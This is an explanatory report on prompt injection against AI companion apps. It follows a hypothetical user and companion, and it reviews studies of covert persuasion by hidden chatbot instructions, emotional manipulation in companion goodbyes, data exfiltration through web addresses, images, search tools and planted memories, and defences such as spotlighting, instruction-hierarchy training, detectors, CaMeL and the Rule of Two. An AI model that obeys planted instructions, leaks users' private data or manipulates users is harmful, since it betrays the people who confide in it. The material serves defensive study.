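There is very little direct evidence of prompt injection in dedicated companion apps, and the broadest security study of these apps did not test for it. Brigham and colleagues searched Apple's and Google's app stores in October 2025 and found 489 apps that advertised AI companionship. They examined 30: the ten with the most reviews, ten chosen at random from the rest of the top tenth, and ten from the remainder. One researcher signed up for each app, went through its menus, created a companion where possible and sent a fixed script of nine messages. This method shows what an ordinary user sees, but not whether a planted instruction would work. The researchers left weaknesses in the models, and how those weaknesses interact with emotional attachment, to future work.

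The study does show how common one precondition is. Sixteen of the 30 apps let users create characters and share them publicly, and 13 of those let creators describe a character in their own words. On these apps, text written by a stranger probably reaches the model with every message, as Mira's character definition does.

The remaining evidence is indirect. Adversa attacked Grok's ordinary web chat, and the tests of companion apps by Liao and colleagues and by Juneja and Lomidze looked for harmful replies, not prompt injection.

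Known leaks outnumber known injections partly because leaks are easier for outsiders to find. Security researchers can search the internet for open databases and count the records, but they have no comparable way to search private chats for injections that worked. Still, on the evidence so far, Sam has more reason to worry about an open database than about a planted instruction, and a small developer who has addressed neither problem should secure the database first.

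### Harm to someone who confides

For Sam, the first harm would be disclosure. People tell companion apps about loneliness, sex, debts, illness and family quarrels. Sam has hidden the panic attacks from everyone at work, and if a manager read about them, the harm would be the same whether the chats leaked from an unsecured server or through instructions injected into a recipe. But a leaked database exposes everyone in it, while an injection normally exposes one user at a time, unless the attacker plants it in a popular character or web page.

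Disclosure does the most harm when it includes a person's name. In September 2024 a hacker stole the database of Muah.AI, an "AI girlfriend" site. Have I Been Pwned's *Muah.AI Data Breach* reports that it held 1.9 million email addresses alongside prompts that were often highly sexual. Many of the addresses appeared to contain people's real names, according to Malwarebytes' *AI girlfriend site breached, user fantasies stolen* (2024).

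Criminals can use data stolen from companion apps for blackmail. *The muah.ai data breach*, a commentary by the law firm Linklaters, mentions reports that criminals used the stolen data for extortion and forced some victims to compromise their employers' computer systems, so the harm can reach organisations with no connection to the app. Malwarebytes told MyLovely.AI's users to expect sextortion too, though this was a prediction rather than a count of cases. A prompt injection that sent out one conversation could give a blackmailer the same kind of material, but no one has reported this happening to a companion app user.

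An attacker could also phish Sam with a message under Mira's name. Most people have learned to be somewhat suspicious of emails from strangers, but this request would arrive in a chat where Sam is used to answering personal questions, and it could mention Ana's wedding. The script flaw that Oversecured found would let an attacker add the message to the chat without involving Mira's model, while a prompt injection would have to get the model to write it.

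Bad advice can do physical harm. If the false memory about Stillwater tea persuaded Sam to stop taking medication, the blogger would have affected Sam's health without stealing anything. An injection that switched off the safety rule could leave someone without a crisis line when they needed it. Companions can also fail people with no attacker involved. Bradbury describes lawsuits by the families of a 14-year-old and a 13-year-old who died by suicide. The suits allege that conversations with Character.AI's chatbots contributed to the deaths.

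A leak could hurt Ana too, and she can neither read the log nor ask Mira's developer to delete the parts about her.

### Covert persuasion

Someone could also plant an instruction that makes a companion try to sway a person's opinions for months without being noticed, but the best test so far suggests that slow, hidden persuasion has only a weak effect.

For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited registered voters in three American states to use a general chatbot they had built. After four weeks of normal use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight more weeks. In one group, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used the chatbot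 without those instructions. At the end, people in one of these two groups had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for one open conversation. The 1-point estimate on its own could be due to chance, although a finer scale built from three questions showed a small effect.

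One reason was that the chatbot had few opportunities to raise basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. The covert arguments, typically a few sentences in a conversation about something else, were also weak. Among people who received at least one because of the hidden instructions, the estimated effect was less than a fifth of the open conversation's. People whose earlier chats had offered the most openings received more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded.

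Compared with people who had the unmodified chatbot, the participants also rated theirs as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. A company that tried this on its own users would risk losing some of them, but the blogger risks less because Sam would probably blame Mira.

No one has run the experiment with a companion, which differs from this chatbot in ways that could make hidden persuasion stronger. Sleep and worry come up with Mira far more often than economic policy does in ordinary chats, although the result about openings suggests that more mentions might not add much. Sam may also have known Mira for years instead of weeks. People in the experiment who trusted the chatbot more shifted somewhat further, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

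The 21 points should also be treated with some caution, because the researchers measured them immediately after the conversation. In a side experiment, they paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to present it favourably, and about 60% of the effect remained three weeks later.

Most attackers need only a small decision from the user, not a change in political convictions. The blogger wants Sam to buy a box of tea, and a phisher wants one password. Companions already openly pressure users into small decisions. The Bureau cites research by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, who analysed 1,200 goodbyes on six popular companion apps and found emotional manipulation, such as appeals to guilt, in 37.4% of the replies. In a follow-up study, these tactics increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. The apps did this without any injected instruction,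 but an injected instruction could make a companion use the same methods. One bad night on which Mira argues at length for tea over medication would put Sam in more danger than months of passing mentions.

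## Can a model be trained or told to ignore injected instructions?

Training has made the strongest models much harder to fool, and a warning or filter sometimes helps a little more, but none of these makes a model immune. An attacker who studies a defence and can keep trying usually gets past it, so published results depend heavily on how hard the testers tried.

Mira's developer can add a warning to the app instructions, mark untrusted text, choose a model trained to give some sources of instructions priority over others, or use a separate program to screen the model's inputs and outputs.

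### Warnings in the app instructions

The easiest defence is a sentence telling the model to treat web pages only as information and ignore any commands in them. It can be used with any model and takes a minute to write, but planted text can override it just as it can override any other rule.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) traces such warnings to the release of GPT-3.5. Developers added short notes that switched a feature off, and attackers soon learned to switch it back on with equally short notes. Developers later chose the position and wording of their warnings more carefully. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so the last thing the model reads is Sam's question about noodles. Another method, RPO, uses software to search for the wording that best blocks a collection of known attacks.

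Instructions in a prompt can prevent mistakes when nobody is trying to get round the instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in which agents used email, sales and other office software to carry out ambiguous requests that made it easy to do something the user didn't want. A written policy on when to ask for approval cut unwanted outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for the newer GPT-6 Astra. Injection is harder to prevent with a warning, because attackers can write their text to get round it.

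### Spotlighting

In 2024 Keegan Hines and colleagues at Microsoft proposed three versions of spotlighting, each of which marks untrusted text differently. The simplest puts a delimiter, such as an unusual string of characters, before and after the recipe page, and the app instructions tell the model not to obey anything in between. An attacker who knows the string can write it into the page to make the untrusted part appear to end early, so the app should choose a new random string each time.

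The second version puts a special character between words, so the reader's tip becomes "peanut^butter^works^just^as^well". An attacker can't escape this marking by planting a fake end marker. The third encodes the whole page, for example as a string of letters and digits, which only a capable model can decode accurately.

Spotlighting works with a rented model, unlike the rotated tokens that Zverev and colleagues built into their models. But the rented model may not have been trained on what the marks mean, and it can still obey instructions in marked text.

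### Training on conflicts between sources

In 2024 Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 to rank instructions by source, with system messages first, then user messages, then tool results. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) calls this the first training-based defence of its kind. Wallace's team generated artificial conversations to teach the model to follow lower-ranked instructions that fitted with higher-ranked ones and ignore those that conflicted. According to *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026), the conflicting instructions included requests for unrelated tasks as well as for the opposite of what the higher-ranked instruction required.

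Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, OpenAI's successor to that work, write the rule as a formula. B₀ is the set of all possible replies, and Cᵢ is the set of replies that satisfy the instructions at level i, counting down from the top:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one reply is in both sets; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

Mira's developer requires the model to include the crisis line whenever a user talks about suicide. If Sam asks for a short answer, the model should write a short reply that includes the crisis line. If Sam asks Mira to leave the crisis line out, the model should ignore the request, because no reply can do that and still meet the developer's requirement.

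Taken literally, the formula gives web pages too much authority. A hidden line asking Mira to praise Stillwater tea doesn't conflict with anything Sam or the developer has written, so the model would answer the question about noodles and praise the tea in the same reply. OpenAI's *Model Spec* is stricter because it gives tool results no authority, so a model also has to learn to ignore web page commands that don't conflict with other instructions.

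Guo and colleagues trained a model to put higher-ranked instructions first, using tasks that a short program can check, such as always including a certain word or never revealing a PIN. A second model, without safety restrictions, writes a lower-ranked message meant to make the first model break the task's instruction. It tests the message on the first model and revises it based on the result. The first model then answers the final version several times and earns a reward for each reply that passes the program's check. The attacks get harder as the first model improves. Because a model could score well by refusing everything, some tasks include requests that only look forbidden, such as one for a password that the instructions describe as not confidential.

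The researchers trained GPT-5 Mini this way. The training raised the share of replies that followed the higher-ranked rule from 63.8% to 88.2% when human testers adapted their attacks to the model.

StruQ and SecAlign, two methods from academic researchers and Meta, aim to separate instructions from data. With StruQ, the app sends the instruction and the data in separate sections, divided by reserved marker tokens, and deletes any imitation of those markers from the data. The model learns from examples where the data contains a planted instruction and the correct answer addresses only the real one.

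SecAlign also shows the model the wrong answer. For a given input x, such as Sam's question and a recipe page with a planted line about tea, the good reply discusses the noodles and the bad one praises the tea. Training reduces this loss:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(good | x) / π₀(good | x)) − log(π(bad | x) / π₀(bad | x))])

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives a reply, π₀ is that probability before training, β is a constant, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the good reply gains probability relative to the bad one, so the model learns both to answer the question and not to obey the planted line. Meta SecAlign is a version of the downloadable model Llama 3.3 70B trained this way.

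Other researchers have since added more levels. The Gravity-Weighted method uses five and penalises violations of higher-ranked rules more heavily. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) attaches a numbered privilege tag to each passage, so one message can contain several levels. That would suit Mira's system block, which mixes text from several authors. But the tags are ordinary text, so the app would have to remove imitation tags from anything a stranger wrote. A single number also can't specify that Mira's author controls her sarcasm but not her safety rule.

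A developer who runs an open model may be able to strengthen its ranking of instructions without training. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, find the attention heads in which lower-ranked text has more influence than higher-ranked text, and adjust the stored numbers through which each passage affects the reply. In controlled tests where instructions from different roles conflicted, this raised the rate at which models of 7 to 70 billion parameters followed the higher-ranked instruction from under 18% to as much as 92%.

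All these methods make mislabelled text more dangerous. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that training causes the model to give more influence to any text the app labels as privileged. Training meant to stop injection therefore helps a visitor who forges a system message, as Kaya and colleagues did, and would also help a hostile author whose character definition sits in Mira's system block.

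### Separate detectors

A detector is a program, separate from the main model, that looks for attacks. An input detector checks the recipe page before the model reads it, and an output detector checks the model's reply or any action it requests. Many input detectors are small language models trained on examples of harmless text and known attacks. They are easy to add to an existing app, though they sometimes block harmless text.

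Some detectors rely on a hidden test instead. Data Sentinel gives the untrusted text to a second model and asks it to ignore the text and repeat a secret key. If the model doesn't repeat the key, the text has probably changed the model's task, so the app rejects the text. MELON runs an agent twice, first with the user's request and then with a harmless request for a summary. If Mira tries to open the blogger's second address in both runs, the instruction to open it probably came from the page rather than from Sam.

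### How adaptive attacks beat earlier defences

*The Attacker Moves Second* is the main test of these earlier defences. Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The original tests mostly used fixed lists of known attacks or generic automated ones. Each adaptive attack instead repeated a cycle of proposing a text, scoring the result and revising the most promising attempts.

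The researchers ran this cycle in four ways. One used the model's mathematics to choose tokens, one trained an attacking model by trial and error, and one had a language model improve a pool of candidate texts. The fourth was a competition with more than 500 human participants and $20,000 in prizes.

The table shows results for the candidate-pool method, which had up to 800 tries per scenario. An agent did office and travel tasks while reading material containing an injection.

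| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive attack | User tasks Gemini completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor (detector) | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
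| PIGuard (detector) | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| MELON (two runs) | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, so a developer who tested only that attack would have thought the model safe. Against Gemini, the adaptive attack typically took between 13 and 46 tries to find a text that worked. PIGuard resisted the attacks best, but with it the agent completed only about half as many tasks.

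Training models to ignore injected instructions did no better. An attacker trained by trial and error beat StruQ in every case tested, often by imitating system messages. Meta SecAlign had reported that fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time. RPO's optimised warning, which is meant to stop jailbreaks, failed against 98% of attacks.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that spotlighting and prompt sandwiching add no protection. The results for GPT-5 Mini are less clear, because the search attack's success rate was 75% without spotlighting and 47% with it. Some of that difference may be chance, since the search ran only once per scenario and its results varied a lot between runs. Human participants beat every challenge, which took only one successful submission each, though fewer than 1% of their submissions worked against GPT-5 Mini with spotlighting.

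These attackers could see how the agent responded, and the automated search also used the detectors' confidence scores. The food blogger starts with neither, but could install Mira's app, share test pages from a new account and watch the replies, which is enough to begin adapting the attack. The researchers left out designs that restrict what an agent can do after reading untrusted text, because most of their attacks could not have worked against such designs.

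### How well current models resist

Newer models do much better, at least against attacks that were not written for them. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, maintains a benchmark of realistic attempts to steal data, destroy files or spend money that succeeded in its public competitions. The table also includes tests with Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, and a browser test by Anthropic. A scenario counts as broken if at least one attempt succeeds, and the Gray Swan benchmark rates are estimates of how often that happens.

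| Model and test | Attacks | Attempts per scenario | Scenarios broken | With injection detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan benchmark | Fixed, from competitions | 15 | 27.0% | Not reported separately |
| GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan benchmark | Fixed, from competitions | 15 | 8.5% | Not reported separately |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Gray Swan benchmark | Fixed, from competitions | 15 | 1.0% | Not reported separately |
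| Claude Fable 5.1, browser use | Fixed, developed against an older Claude model | 10 | 10 of 110 | 0 of 110 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, computer use | Shade, optimised on the same scenarios | 200 | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, coding | Stronger Shade, optimised on the same scenarios | 200 | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |

Gray Swan ran its benchmark for both companies, but with slightly different sets of attacks and different safeguards, so the figures for Astra and Fable are not strictly comparable. In Anthropic's comparison, the best model from another company was Gemini 3.7 Flash at 9.2%, and most others were between 24% and 53%. The Claude results date from September 2026, before Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

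OpenAI also tested Astra with its own automated attacker, GPT-Red. Astra resisted 99.79% of its indirect injections, up from 96.23%, and 99.99% of attempts by a user to override higher-ranked instructions. But OpenAI had also trained Astra against GPT-Red's attacks, so the test attacks were much like those used in training. The 8.5% rate on Gray Swan's benchmark is a useful check on these figures, although that benchmark allows 15 attempts.

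The last row of the table shows that a persistent attacker can still succeed in almost every coding scenario. Anthropic's detectors, which inspect tool results before the model acts on them, cut the share of successful attempts from 56.87% to 12.80%. But they protected only two more scenarios, because an attacker with 200 tries can fail most of them and still succeed. In the browser test, a second detector also checked the actions the model requested, and no attack got past the combination.

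In the coding test, a separate filter flagged about 64% of requests as possible hacking, and Anthropic's system passed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Every successful attack came through that older model. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack, but the filter had probably removed the most hostile requests first. A companion app that sends some messages to a cheaper model to save money would have the same weakness, because an attack would only have to succeed against the cheaper model.

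### Why a low rate can still be too high

An attacker who fails can often try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each injection attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is about 63%. At Astra's failure rate of 0.21% against GPT-Red's indirect attacks, that chance would be about 19%.

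Attempts are rarely independent, because some situations are much easier to exploit than others and successes cluster there. In the computer-use test, attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 5 of 2,800 attempts, all in the same scenario. VentureBeat reports a similar pattern for Claude Opus 4.6, an early 2026 model. A single attack on it in a graphical interface worked 17.8% of the time without safeguards. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would have passed 99% by the 24th attempt, but the actual figure after 200 was 78.6%. The formula overstates the danger in cases like these, where many of the attempts go to scenarios where attacks almost never succeed.

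It can also understate the danger, because an adaptive attacker learns from each failure, and the hundredth attempt may be far more likely to work than the first. Sam can learn this way by rewording a request after Mira refuses, and a button that generates a new reply makes it easier to try again.

An injection on a web page doesn't adapt when it fails, but many people may read the page. If 200,000 users share the blogger's page once each and the planted line works 0.1% of the time, the expected number of victims is 200,000 × 0.001 = 200. That average holds even if the attempts aren't independent, but the actual number could then vary much more. The same wording goes to the same model each time, and it may work on nearly every user whose app has stored a certain kind of memory and on nobody else.

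### What is different for companion apps

Few of these figures come from the models that a small companion developer would probably use. Weaker models can be more vulnerable without a defence, and the same defences can reduce their usefulness more. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, the fixed attack worked on an undefended Llama 3.3 70B 35% of the time, compared with 0% for GPT-5 Mini. Adding spotlighting reduced the share of user tasks that Llama completed from 57% to 39%, but hardly changed Gemini's. A developer who copies a defence from a study of a stronger model may therefore make Mira less useful without making it much safer.

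Role-play models may be more vulnerable to injected instructions, because developers tune them to stay in character and go along with a scene. Several such models leaked their secret in the tests by Serpa and colleagues, but the tuning may not be the cause, since these models also differed from the strongest ones in size and age. To find out, researchers would have to attack the same model before and after role-play tuning.

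Stricter training could also make a companion less pleasant to talk to. After Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 Mini, its score on a measure of the response styles users prefer fell from 0.46 to 0.40. Its replies beat those of an older OpenAI model 66% of the time, down from 71%. The tests used general chats, so the effect on role-play could be smaller or larger.

A model can become more resistant without refusing more harmless requests. The same training raised GPT-5 Mini's score on harmless requests that look like forbidden ones from 79% to 100%, because it included examples of such requests. OpenAI likewise reports that Astra resists jailbreaks better than its predecessors while refusing fewer harmless requests. Limits can also be narrow. One of Astra's rules for teenagers bars romantic role-play with users OpenAI believes are under 18 but still allows other fiction.

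Fiction is still hard for every method here. One text that defeated RPO presented a dangerous request as material for a spy thriller, and ordinary conversations with a companion are also full of invented spies, captains and orders. A detector that blocked anything resembling a command would interrupt Sam's sea stories, but if it ignored fiction, it would miss attacks written as stories.

Mira's developer could test for both errors by writing requests in pairs, one harmless and one that tries to cancel the safety rule. For example, one request could ask for a lighthouse keeper, and the other for a lighthouse keeper to whom no rules apply. The developer should run each pair many times, reword the attacks that fail, and count both the harmless requests that Mira refuses and the attacks that succeed.

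## How can an app limit the damage when the model is fooled?

Some injections will probably work no matter how well a developer tests Mira. The damage they do depends on the app's ordinary code, which carries out the model's requests. That code can refuse a request, and nothing the blogger writes on the recipe page can change the refusal.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares the problem to customer service. A company expects some callers to deceive its staff, so its software caps the refunds staff can give.

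### Six restricted designs

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent can be reliably secure with current models. They recommend narrower agents and describe six designs, based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

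| Design | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Very little through outside text, because the model reads none |
| Plan then execute | The model commits to a list of actions before it reads outside text | Change the content of a planned action, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document alone and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about the attacker's own document |
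| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools but never sees untrusted text; another reads that text but has no tools | Falsify what the reading model extracts |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and sends untrusted text to a model without tools | Change the content of a planned action |
| Context minimisation | The app turns the user's message into a request, then deletes the message from the context | Distort the request |

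In the paper's email assistant example, a plan made in advance prevents a stranger's email from adding a step, such as forwarding the inbox. But if the user asks for a reply to that email, hidden text in it can still cause the reply to include private details, perhaps encoded in invisible characters.

These designs protect an app's actions better than its replies, which is a problem for a companion app because its main product is conversation. Context minimisation suits a shop that can turn a customer's question into a database search and then delete the question. But Mira couldn't comfort Sam about a bad night if the app had just deleted Sam's message describing it.

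### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, is the best-known example of the code-then-execute design. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains how CaMeL fixes a weakness in the dual LLM design, which Willison proposed in 2023.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send Bob a reminder about a meeting. CaMeL handles the request in five steps:

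1. A privileged model, which sees only the user's request, writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. The program fetches the latest email.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email and extracts an address.
4. The software running the program records that the address came from an email, and is therefore untrusted.
5. Before sending the reminder, the software checks the recipient against a policy. It sends the message to a known address and asks the user about an unknown one.

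With the dual LLM design alone, an attacker's email could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, and the assistant would send the message there. CaMeL catches the substitution because it tracks where each value came from. The check in the last step is ordinary code, so persuasive wording has no effect on it.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) identifies three gaps in CaMeL: it treats the initial request as trusted, does not prevent manipulated output, and can leak information through side channels, which are indirect signs of what the program is doing. The first two are serious for a companion app because Sam's request may include a message pasted from a friend, and an attacker may want to manipulate Mira's reply.

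CaMeL also needs a description of what each tool will return, because the privileged model writes the code to process the result before the tool runs. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the system to several cooperating agents, treats writing these descriptions as a small, one-time job. That is reasonable for a calendar, whose entries all have the same fields, but less so for food blogs, whose pages vary more.

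### The cost in completed tasks

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on simulated banking, workplace chat and travel tasks. An automated attacker revised each injection over six rounds, based only on whether earlier versions had worked. The table compares each model with and without CaMeL. The task completion figures are from runs without an attack.

| Model | Attacks that worked, no defence | Attacks that worked, CaMeL | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL |
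|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.4% | 0.0% | 66.7% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.7% | 0.3% | 63.2% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16.5% | 0.5% | 89.5% | 38.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 8.7% | 1.8% | 77.2% | 52.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.8% | 0.5% | 70.2% | 40.4% |

CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks but greatly reduced task completion. The tradeoff was especially poor for Claude Haiku 4.5, which already resisted most attacks. CaMeL lowered its attack success rate by about one percentage point and its task completion rate by 30 points.

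At least for these smaller models, the later tests don't support the claim in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) that CaMeL's task performance is comparable to that of an undefended agent. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a similar result from an adapted version of CaMeL, which stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks. The paper's own system, also called SecureClaw, completed 59 but let a few attacks through.

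Another successor, ROPE, comes from some of the same researchers as AutoDojo. It lets an agent use a sensitive value, such as a payment recipient, only if the value can be traced back to the user. On a second set of more open-ended tasks, GPT-4o-mini completed 43.3% with ROPE and 46.7% without it, while the success rate of adaptive attacks fell from 59.1% to 2.9%. Tracking where data comes from therefore doesn't have to reduce task completion as much as it does in CaMeL, though in both comparisons the researchers were testing their own system.

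*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) extended the approach to agents with lasting memory. In its example, an agent stores an invoice containing an attacker's bank details on Monday, and the user asks the agent to pay it on Tuesday. SPA shows the planning model only a description of each stored item, not its contents. When the plan uses an item, the software retrieves it with a label showing how far to trust it. On single requests, an agent that planned in advance let 0.4% of attacks through and completed 53.0% of tasks. Adding the label checks stopped the remaining four of the 949 attacks, but task completion fell to 29.0%.

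The checks interfere so much with legitimate tasks because many of those tasks require the agent to use outside information to decide what to do. For example, an agent can't pay a bill without using the account number on it. Girrens and Wang used one small model, and they acknowledge that their attack is a weak test of planted memories.

These figures probably overstate how much a companion app would lose, since most of Mira's messages need no tools. Nobody has measured that loss.

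### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is simpler to apply. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrusted input.
- **B:** it has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate with the outside.

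An agent that needs all three should have a person approve its actions, or use another reliable check. Meta based the rule partly on Willison's lethal trifecta, but C also covers actions that send no data out, such as deleting a file. Saving a memory would count too.

In Meta's example, an email assistant could forward an inbox to an attacker. The developer could let it read mail only from trusted senders (removing A), keep it away from real private data (removing B), or restrict it to trusted recipients and drafts the user has checked (limiting C).

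Mira handles untrusted input and has access to private data in every chat, so under Meta's rule anything she does beyond replying needs a check. Meta treats a fresh context as a new session, but a planted memory can carry untrusted text into a chat that contains no web page. Mira's developer should therefore treat any memory of uncertain origin as untrusted input.

When OpenAI launched its ChatGPT Atlas browser in October 2025, it limited the agent mode's access to private data but did not remove it. Agent mode could operate websites but could not use ChatGPT's memories or saved passwords, according to a help page that Simon Willison quotes. It could still act in accounts where the user was logged in, unless the user chose a logged-out mode.

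### Controls on web addresses

Most products that limit the model's ability to send data out start with web addresses, since an address can carry private data. A list of approved websites can fail because an approved site may redirect visitors elsewhere, or because the list goes out of date. Salesforce's AI agent allowed images from a domain whose registration had expired. Researchers at Noma Security registered the domain and showed that they could collect customers' details through it.

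OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a check on the exact address instead. ChatGPT loads an address automatically only if a separate web crawler, with no access to anyone's conversations, has already found it on the public web. An address containing information about Sam's panic attacks would fail this check, and ChatGPT would then try another site or show the user a warning.

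Anthropic introduced a simpler rule in September 2025 for the page-reading tool it offers developers. Claude can open an address that has already appeared in the conversation but can't compose a new one. The rule still allowed addresses found on fetched pages, and Ayush Paul's later attack on Claude's memories relied on Claude following those links.

Attackers can also steal data through a search tool. The search tool in Notion's AI agent accepted full web addresses, and the researcher Abi Raghuram showed that hidden text in a PDF could make the agent use it to send out a client list. A developer who restricts page fetching therefore has to restrict searches as well.

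ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode goes further by removing features. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*, it disables live browsing, agent mode, deep research, image retrieval and file downloads. ChatGPT can still read stored copies of web pages, so its browsing requests never reach an attacker's server. Willison (2026) welcomed the setting and quoted OpenAI's warning that an injection could still affect "the behavior or accuracy of a response".

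### Mira redesigned

This redesign still lets the model read a web page and Sam's memories together, so Mira can notice the peanut butter, but it stops the model from acting on what it reads. It combines measures from several products and papers, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

When Sam shares a link, the app takes the address directly from Sam's message and fetches that page once. The model can't request another page, run a search or save a memory while it answers. After the reply, the app removes the page's text from the conversation history.

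The app also stops relying on Mira to give Sam the crisis line number. A separate program reads Sam's messages without the character definition or any web page, and the app shows the number outside the chat if Sam mentions suicide. The program can miss an indirect remark, so the safety rule stays in the app instructions too.

The model may let a source influence more than the middle column allows. The app's code enforces the last column.

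| Source of text | What it may influence | What it may never do |
|---|---|---|
| App instructions | Everything Mira writes, within the model maker's rules | Contain access keys or other secrets |
| Character definition | Mira's personality, history and way of speaking | Hide the crisis line, open a page or save a memory |
| User profile | The name and language Mira uses | Contain anything beyond a few short fields |
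| Retrieved memories | What Mira knows about Sam | Start an action or come from another user's store |
| Conversation history | The topic and tone of the chat | Enter from the phone under a false label, or count as approval for a new action |
| Text Sam pastes | Mira's answer about that text | Open the links inside it unless Sam taps them |
| Fetched page | Mira's answer about that page | Open another page, load an image or save a memory |
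| Email, if Sam connects a mailbox | A summary or a draft reply | Choose a recipient or send the draft |
| Sam's new message | The conversation, and which page the app opens | Reach another user's data or turn off the crisis-line program |
| Mira's reply | What Sam reads | Run as code, load an image or open a link |

Several of these limits depend on where the app stores data. The conversation history and the access keys stay on the server, and the phone sends only Sam's new message. Each user has a separate memory store, and the server selects the store based on the login, so the model can't select another user's.

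The app displays replies as plain text. It removes invisible characters and never loads outside images. It also shows links in full without making them clickable, so a label such as "full recipe" can't hide an address with private information at the end.

If Sam connects a mailbox, the app shows Sam the recipient and full text of each message before sending it. Calendar invitations need the same check because they also reach other people. The app displays the approval box itself and describes the action in fixed wording. If Mira asked for approval in the chat instead, an attacker who had fooled the model could also choose the reasons Sam was given for agreeing.

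Developers need logs to investigate attacks, but a complete log would expose Sam's secrets to staff and thieves. The routine log therefore records which tool the model requested, whether the app allowed it, and the reference numbers of the memories involved. For web requests, it keeps only the site's name from the address. The app keeps the full context in a separate encrypted store for a few days. Staff can open it only for a stated reason, such as a complaint from Sam, and the system records each time they do. Staff view both logs as plain text, and any model that scans them can read only one user's data at a time and cannot use tools.

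### The recipe page again

Suppose Sam shares the blogger's noodle recipe again, and the hidden line fools the model completely.

The model writes a request to open the blogger's second address, and the request mentions Sam's panic attacks. The app refuses it because Sam's message did not contain that address, so the blogger receives nothing. The developer can see in the log that the recipe page led to a refused request, then investigate the page and warn other users.

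If the hidden line asks for an image instead, Sam sees a line of text and no image loads. A script also appears as ordinary text. The attempt to plant a false memory about Stillwater tea fails because the app saves nothing while the model is processing the page.

The model could still put a secret into a web address in its reply. Sam might copy the address into a browser, especially if the secret looks like a meaningless string of letters and digits. The app could remove every address that Sam had not shared first, but then Mira could never recommend a website.

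The redesign doesn't stop misleading replies. An instruction in the page could still make Mira praise the tea, turn cold towards Sam or leave out the warning about peanut butter. Leaving out the warning could be more dangerous than the theft. The app could search each page for words on a list of Sam's allergies and display its own warning. That would catch "peanut butter" but miss "groundnut paste" unless the developer had included that term, and no word list covers bad advice about medication or family quarrels.

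The misleading reply also stays in the history after the app removes the page, so the app may still save Sam's answer to that reply as a memory in the next turn.

### What the controls cost a companion

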